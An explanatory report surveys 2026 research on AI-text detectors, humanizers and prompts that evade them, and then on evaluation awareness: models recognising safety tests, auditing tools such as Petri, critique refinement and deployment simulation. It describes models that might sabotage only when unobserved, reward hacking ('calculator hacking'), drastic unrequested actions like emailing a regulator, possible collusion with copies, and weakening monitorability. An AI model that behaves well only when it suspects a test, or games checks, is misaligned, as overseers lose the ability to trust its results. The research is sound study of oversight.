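In a notice of May 13, 2026, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that in the preceding weeks it had labeled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It released version 3.3 to fix this, and reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7. The notice doesn't give the underlying rates, so a threefold improvement could mean catching 90% of AI text instead of 30%, or missing 1% instead of 3%.

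Pangram 4 followed in July. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company measured a false negative rate of 0.34% on its own benchmarks and a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000 human documents. Pangram says the detector catches 98.8% of the output of 13 common humanizers. Pangram 4 is six times the size of its predecessor and misses a sixth as many AI texts, which implies that the predecessor missed about 2%. Outside researchers measured much higher miss rates for that predecessor on scientific abstracts, so the company's benchmarks probably contain easier text on average.

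### Between a new model and the next update

Ren and colleagues tested Pangram on abstracts by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on March 5, 2026. Pangram labelled only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Its performance recovered after the May update, so for roughly ten weeks most of the study's GPT-5.4 abstracts would have passed as human.

Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text during that period. Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of their texts or the wording of their prompt may explain the difference. Pangram evidently did have trouble with some kinds of text, since its May notice lists GPT-5.4 among the models for which its detection had improved.

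Nakajima and Mizuno studied the same problem over a longer period, using 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version reduced 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT to their key points, then wrote new abstracts from those points. Nakajima and Mizuno trained small RoBERTa classifiers on the results and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

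Classifiers trained on the version they were judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Those trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23. These two models also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. Detection therefore dropped sharply at particular releases rather than declining steadily as models improved.

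Classifiers trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 also failed in the other direction, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The two models probably differ from human writing in different ways. If GPT-5.6 wrote like GPT-4 but somewhat closer to people, a classifier sensitive enough to catch GPT-5.6 should have caught GPT-4 easily. A classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer's writing also detected it easily, catching 97.4% of its rewrites, so the signature had changed without becoming much weaker.

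*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found a similar pattern among non-commercial detectors. Fine-tuned classifiers had AUROCs of at least 0.994 on text like their training data, but no detector worked reliably across both new models and new subjects.

A company has to cover all these signatures at once, because people keep using older models and the text those models wrote stays in circulation. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 classifiers and flagged an abstract if any one of them flagged it. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each classifier added its own false positives. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and training it on more examples didn't help.

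A larger detector might do better on new models. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained a detector with 9 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Nakajima and Mizuno's, on text from 14 models and tested it on a 15th. Its detection rate was on average only 4 to 7 percentage points lower than that of a detector also trained on the 15th model. However, the training data included close relatives of some of the held-out models, so this was an easier test than a sharp change like Muse-Glimmer.

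In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, the May 2026 version of Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of AI rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, which came out after that update. The miss rate had no clear relation to a model's age, but it varied by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. Pangram has since retired this version, and Nakajima and Mizuno didn't test Pangram 4.

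### Misses that depend on the threshold

If its maker sets a strict threshold, a detector can also miss AI text that its score separates quite well from human writing. Huang and colleagues removed passages from mathematical papers written before ChatGPT and had AI models write replacements. When Pangram 4 was given the papers' typesetting code, it caught 36% of the proofs that five leading models wrote, up from 13% for the May version. When Huang and colleagues lowered Pangram 4's threshold until it flagged 0.1% of human passages, it caught 88% of the proofs.

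This threshold was set using only 3,000 human passages and allows about three false positives among them, so the 88% is imprecise. But most of the difference was evidently already present in Pangram's scores. With text extracted from a PDF, which is usually all a reader has, lowering the threshold raised the catch rate from 32% to 66%. Extraction scrambles formulas and loses some of the evidence. Huang and colleagues' detector, which examines an image of the page, caught 92% at the same false positive rate.

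Pangram deliberately misses some humanized text to limit false positives. It says that several of its internal models detect such text almost perfectly but produce more false positives. A low catch rate at the default setting may therefore reflect a company's caution as much as the strength of the signature.

### What humanizers do

Tests of humanizers disagree widely. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite 642 published abstracts in three ways, then ran the rewrites through a humanizer called Undetectable AI. Before humanizing, Pangram 3.2 missed between 13% and 20% of the rewrites, depending on the abstracts' age, and GPTZero missed about 40%. After humanizing, each detector missed at least 96%.

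Pangram 3.2 was the version before the May update, which the company says doubled the number of commercially humanized texts its detector catches. Doubling a catch rate below 4% would still leave most of these abstracts undetected, though the gain may vary between humanizers.

But *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reported poor results for the same humanizer, Undetectable AI, using data from a public leaderboard for October 2026. The leaderboard runs essays, business emails, news articles and other AI texts through 11 commercial humanizers and scores the results with seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the top tool, WriteHuman. The texts, the detectors and probably the version of the humanizer all differed from Karr and colleagues' study, so there is no way to tell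 which difference mattered. A humanizer's success on one kind of text against two detectors is a poor guide to how it will do in other conditions.

Humanizers often change facts as well as style. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived rewriting. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were sample wordings or rhetorical questions, which a rewriter can change without making the text false. Even when only numbers and names are counted, 10 of the 11 tools altered at least one in at least a fifth of the documents.

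This damage may be avoidable. When instructed to preserve every fact in passages from US government agencies, an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters kept at least 97% of numbers and names. Wang and colleagues also found no reliable relation between evading detectors and altering facts. The tools that evaded detectors best tended to alter more facts, but with only 11 tools, this could be due to chance.

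Humanized text that evaded the usual detectors could still be distinguished from human writing. Wang and colleagues used Jev, a general-purpose model that returns probabilities for a set of options, to estimate whether a person or an AI had written each passage. It separated the open humanizer's output from the human originals with an AUROC of 0.86, while four established detectors scored 0.65 to 0.69. At its default threshold of 50%, Jev labelled 24% of the human passages as AI, so it would need a stricter threshold in practice.

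Users can also prompt a model to do what a humanizer does. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent repeatedly revise a rewriting prompt, using a detector's results as feedback. The final prompt lowered the share of AI abstracts that Pangram caught from 96% to 27%. The researchers then repeated the test for several rounds against their own classifier, retraining it each time on the output of all the earlier prompts. The agent needed more attempts in later rounds but always succeeded, and in the last round the retrained classifier caught only 49% of AI sentences.

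A different kind of detector caught 99% of them, so they still differed from human writing in ways the old classifier couldn't detect. This detector learns from text known to be human-written and from an unlabelled batch of the texts it has to judge. It is trained to accept the human text and as little of the batch as possible, so it rejects whatever in the batch doesn't resemble human writing. It needs no labelled examples of the new evasion, but the batch must contain enough of it.

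### Whether retraining restores detection

Defenders of AI detection can point out that retraining has worked so far. Pangram's detection of GPT-5.4 text recovered within about ten weeks, Pangram caught every plainly prompted passage in Epoch AI's audit, and classifiers retrained on fresh examples detected every model generation that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. If models' writing were becoming indistinguishable from people's, such classifiers should do worse on each new generation, but there was little sign of this on scientific abstracts up to August 2026.

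A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that detectors need updates because the old signatures don't last. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifier, trained on GPT-4 alone, caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. On this view, the updated product detects a different signature under the same name, and anyone who relied on it between a new model's release and the next update got verdicts based partly on a signature the new model no longer produced.

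These readings are compatible, and the evidence mostly supports both. Particular signatures disappear, sometimes with a single release, and new ones have so far taken their place. In most cases nobody seems to have intended this displacement. Which reading matters more depends on how the detector is used. A publisher that can wait and rescan its archive benefits from each detector update, but a teacher who has to grade an essay this week has only the current version.

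Retraining also requires text known to be written by people, and the supply of such text is ageing. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on human sentences from 2010, as though chatbots had arrived that year. The classifiers correctly recognised 86% of human sentences from 2010 but 73% of those from 2020. Real detectors learn mostly from human writing from before 2022, so their false positives could gradually increase as people's writing changes, even if AI writing stayed the same. Pangram did not show this problem with the older human texts in these audits, but those texts came from the same period as its training data.

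None of these studies reports that a leading AI laboratory trains its main models against a detector. Ren and colleagues mention several groups that fine-tune models to evade Pangram, but don't identify any as a leading laboratory. Detectors' lapses after new model releases aren't good evidence of such training either. Nakajima and Mizuno link the sharpest failures to changes in vocabulary, which could result from any change in training, and Xu and colleagues showed that base models can pass as human without being trained against a detector. Direct evidence about detector rewards still comes mainly from experiments like those of Nicks and colleagues. As far as the public record goes, commercial detectors have been keeping up with leading models that weren't trained to evade them.

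## Safety tests that models can tell from real use

Many safety tests are conversations in which one AI model plays the user and another is tested. The tested model acts as the detector. Like a student using a humanizer, the evaluator wants the AI-written conversation to pass as real, but the evaluator's purpose is to make the test more informative.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, runs tests of this kind. An auditor model receives a short instruction, for example to find out whether the target, the model under test, would secretly sabotage a research project. The auditor then writes almost everything the target sees, including the user's messages and the results of tool calls. If the target opens a file, the auditor makes up its contents. A judge model then rates the transcript for misbehaviour. AI companies report the results in system cards, the documents they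 publish about new models.

The auditor can reveal in many ways that the target is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) observed in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that, without enough guidance, the auditor may give the target suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results or play an unconvincing user. They ran their tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release.

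### What recognition does to a test result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A good test result is evidence about real use only if the model would behave the same way there. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in tests it recognised and behave differently after release. Souly and colleagues had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught. If such a model recognised every test, its results would look the same as those of a well-behaved model.

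Recognising a test doesn't always make a model's behaviour look better, though. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a wrong description moved its success rate in the opposite direction from a correct one. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would heed in ordinary work.

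*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that some newer models are more sensitive. The task tempted models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

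*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The range for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, so readers can't tell how far or in which direction to adjust the safety results.

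### Voiced and unvoiced awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions, in its answer or written reasoning, that it may be in a test. These rates vary widely. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six open models answered prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 0.2% of each model's answers showed explicit awareness. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before acting, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

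The two studies used different tests, so comparing their figures directly would be misleading. A model that says it might be in a test doesn't necessarily believe that it is. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Researchers check for this by showing the model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.2 at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, an advantage of about 94 percentage points in the terms used for text detectors. Yet while taking the alignment tests, it voiced awareness in only 1.2% of cases in one group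 and 26.8% in the other.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats how often models say they are being tested as a lower limit on their awareness of tests. It treats their ability to recognise a test when asked as probably closer to an upper limit. A model told to look for signs of a test may find some it would never have considered while working.

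Models can recognise a test without saying so, which makes a fall in how often they mention being tested hard to interpret. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, note such a fall in several recent system cards, which could mean either that the newer models recognise fewer tests or that they say so less often. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising what a model wrote about its shortcuts made it mention them less, but did not show that it took fewer.

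Readings of a model's internal activity might reveal that it has recognised a test without saying so, but researchers can't easily check these methods because they rarely know whether a model recognised a particular test. To create cases where they would know, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to add a marker to its final response whenever it recognised a test, and to keep both the marker and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The methods they tried couldn't yet reliably detect this recognition, even when it depended on simple cues. For now, evaluators depend heavily on what models write, which may become a poorer guide. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated.

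### Selecting the most realistic version of a test

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's audits more realistic by using the target's own ability to recognise them. Their method, critique refinement, runs every time the auditor takes an action, such as writing a user message or a tool result.

The auditor drafts an action. A copy of the target reads the draft along with the conversation so far and explains what would make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. After a second round, the surviving version competes with three others produced the same way, and only the winner enters the conversation. Each action takes 12 drafts and revisions, eight critiques and 11 comparisons, whereas ordinary Petri uses a single draft.

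To measure the result, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the target pairs of transcripts, one from a finished audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the target picks the audit. It would be 50% if the target couldn't tell the two apart. The win rate is roughly one minus the target's AUROC as a detector, so a win rate of 10% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90. The table gives the results for 149 audit instructions.

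| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Pairs in which the target still identified the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 94% |

The method helped with every target but left all of them far from 50%. It closed 40% of the distance to 50% for Sonnet 4.6, but only about 10% for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

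Even a small rise in the win rate could make a set of tests more useful. Suppose a deceptive model misbehaves whenever it mistakes a test for real use. Over 149 audits, it would misbehave about three times if it made that mistake 2% of the time, and about ten times if the rate were 7%. However, the win rate comes from comparing finished transcripts, so it doesn't measure how often a model is fooled while working. And a more cautious model might misbehave only when it was nearly certain it wasn't being tested.

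In a version of the experiment with 11 rounds of criticism, the average score for voiced awareness on Opus 4.7 fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. Opus 4.7 could still pick out the audit in 89% of pairs, even though an evaluator who read only its reasoning might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The same version of the method moved the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, further from 50%. Haiku already rated ordinary audits as more realistic than real transcripts in 66% of pairs, and critique refinement raised this to 83%. Someone who inverted Haiku's verdicts could therefore identify the refined audits more reliably than the ordinary ones, as with the text detectors whose scores reversed. The procedure always keeps the version that looks most real, and it doesn't stop at 50%. Overshooting may do little harm when Haiku is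 the model being tested, since it evidently doesn't find the audits suspicious.

### Realism at the expense of the test's purpose

The easiest way to make a sabotage test look like ordinary work is to remove the opportunity for sabotage, so Ahlqvist and colleagues had judge models rate from 0 to 1 how closely each audit followed its instruction. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5 as the target, and fell less with the other three targets.

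GPT-5.5's critiques caused its steeper fall. Only about 9% of them took the audit's goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. In a trial with ten audits, the rating recovered when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead. Drift doesn't explain all of the gain in realism, because win rates also rose among audits that followed their instructions about as well as before. But Ahlqvist and colleagues found no way to avoid drift completely. Extra rounds of criticism raised realism most but steadily increased drift, while choosing among more drafts hardly raised realism. This is another case of over-optimisation, with realism as the proxy for a good test.

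Greater realism also changed which misbehaviour the audits found. The refined audits were longer, more gradual and less blatant. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, whereas in the ordinary audits the harm was stated openly and the model refused. GPT-5.5's overall misbehaviour score fell. Much of its misbehaviour in the ordinary audits had consisted of drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits no longer created the situations that provoked them. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. A more realistic test may therefore give a different result because the situation has changed, rather than because the model has stopped adjusting its behaviour for an evaluator.

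Evaluators could instead use the extra computation for longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns, up from 30, and let it go back and try different approaches. This uncovered more misbehaviour than critique refinement did. But even when they picked the most realistic attempt from each audit, the win rate on Sonnet 4.6 was 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same instructions. They recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game their tests. They recommend critique refinement for evaluators who worry that a model does game them.

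Critique refinement works by selection at run time and leaves every model's weights unchanged, so the next audit has to repeat all the work. A developer could instead train the auditor, rewarding it whenever the target mistakes an audit for real use. Each audit would then take less work, but an auditor trained against one fixed target might only replace the old signs of a test with new ones, as language models did with the signs of AI output when researchers trained them against a fixed detector. The next model to be tested would also be a new detector, and probably a better one.

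Of these studies, the one by Williams and colleagues comes closest to training an auditor in this way. They used one model to simulate tool results and another to detect the simulation. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternated between improving the two models' prompts. This works like a GAN but changes prompts instead of weights.

Using the target model as critic and selector also gives it some influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit this by colluding with its copies. They saw no sign of collusion, but they didn't investigate it.

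### Reusing real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoided most of the need to imitate real use by starting with real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, uses a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for misbehaviour.

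Williams and colleagues measured voiced awareness, answers to direct questions, and metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody might oversee or grade the model's work. On all three measures, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use. In conventional alignment tests, voiced awareness was 67 to 1,489 times as common as in real use, and metagaming was 516 to 634 times as common. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 flagged conventional tests only 18 to 19 times as often as real conversations, but it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, so the ratio couldn't have been higher than about 19.

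Copying real openings works so well because it leaves almost nothing to detect. An auditor that imitates users has to remove every difference the target might notice, since a single remaining cue can be enough to reveal the test. GPT-5.2's reasoning often mentioned plain cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. A random sample of real openings has the same distribution as real use, so no detector can tell the two apart. A more capable model therefore gains no advantage with copied openings, but it may notice flaws in an imitation that earlier models missed.

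In practice the match isn't exact. People's use of chatbots changes over time, and before a release the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model. The comparison of awareness rates avoided the second difference because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style, so the factor of 2.6 may be somewhat optimistic for a test before release.

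A realistic test should also predict how a model will behave after release. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's collection of challenging prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

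The worst of these forecasts concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A test can therefore be inaccurate even when models rarely suspect they are being tested, because such differences can change a model's behaviour without making it suspicious.

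Only developers have large, recent collections of their users' conversations. Outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat are less accurate than those based on OpenAI's own data, but still useful. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's data.

### Where tools and high stakes give a test away

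Tools are much harder to copy than conversations. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Evaluators also cannot run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might cause the harm they are testing for. So another model has to imitate the tools' results.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 tried to tell the real last turn of a session from a simulated one. With a basic simulator, it wrongly chose the simulated turn in 11.6% of pairs. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulator had real material to copy, namely the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

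Parity with one judge doesn't prove that the two are indistinguishable, and the same is true of the image generator RealGen, which reached 50.2% against photographs. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed flaws that a different model would detect. It judged only the final turn of each session, and small errors could accumulate over a long task in which every tool result was invented.

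Ahlqvist and colleagues ran each target inside a coding program that developers use, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and list of tools were genuine, but the auditor still controlled what happened. In coding audits, this setup raised the win rate from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% on Opus 4.8. Adding critique refinement produced the highest win rate for every target, though GPT-5.5's was still only 9%.

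A model can recognise a test from its subject even if the simulated environment is perfect. To separate the effects of subject and environment, Souly and colleagues summarised tasks from their own institute's Claude Code sessions and reran them in an improved version of Petri. When they asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, the best model was right in 62% of pairs, and most did worse than chance. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because these involved higher stakes and more sensitive work than the real sessions did.

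Newer models seem to be better at recognising even simulations of ordinary tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues began audits with the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, then compared each audit with the original session. The win rate stayed below 20% on both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whether the audits used critique refinement or the real coding program. The two studies used different sessions and simulators, so the models' progress may explain only part of the difference.

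High-stakes tasks are rare in real use, so evaluators can't easily find examples to copy. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To test whether a model would sabotage research, evaluators usually have to invent an opportunity for it to do so.

Souly and colleagues argue that the damage may be limited when a model recognises a test from the task alone. The same situation in real use would give the model the same grounds for suspicion, so its behaviour in the test could still be representative. This is reasonable as long as nothing in the environment separates the invented situation from a real one and high-stakes tasks remain equally suspicious. As companies give models more high-stakes work, such a task becomes weaker evidence of a test, and a model that had behaved well only because it suspected a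 test might stop doing so.
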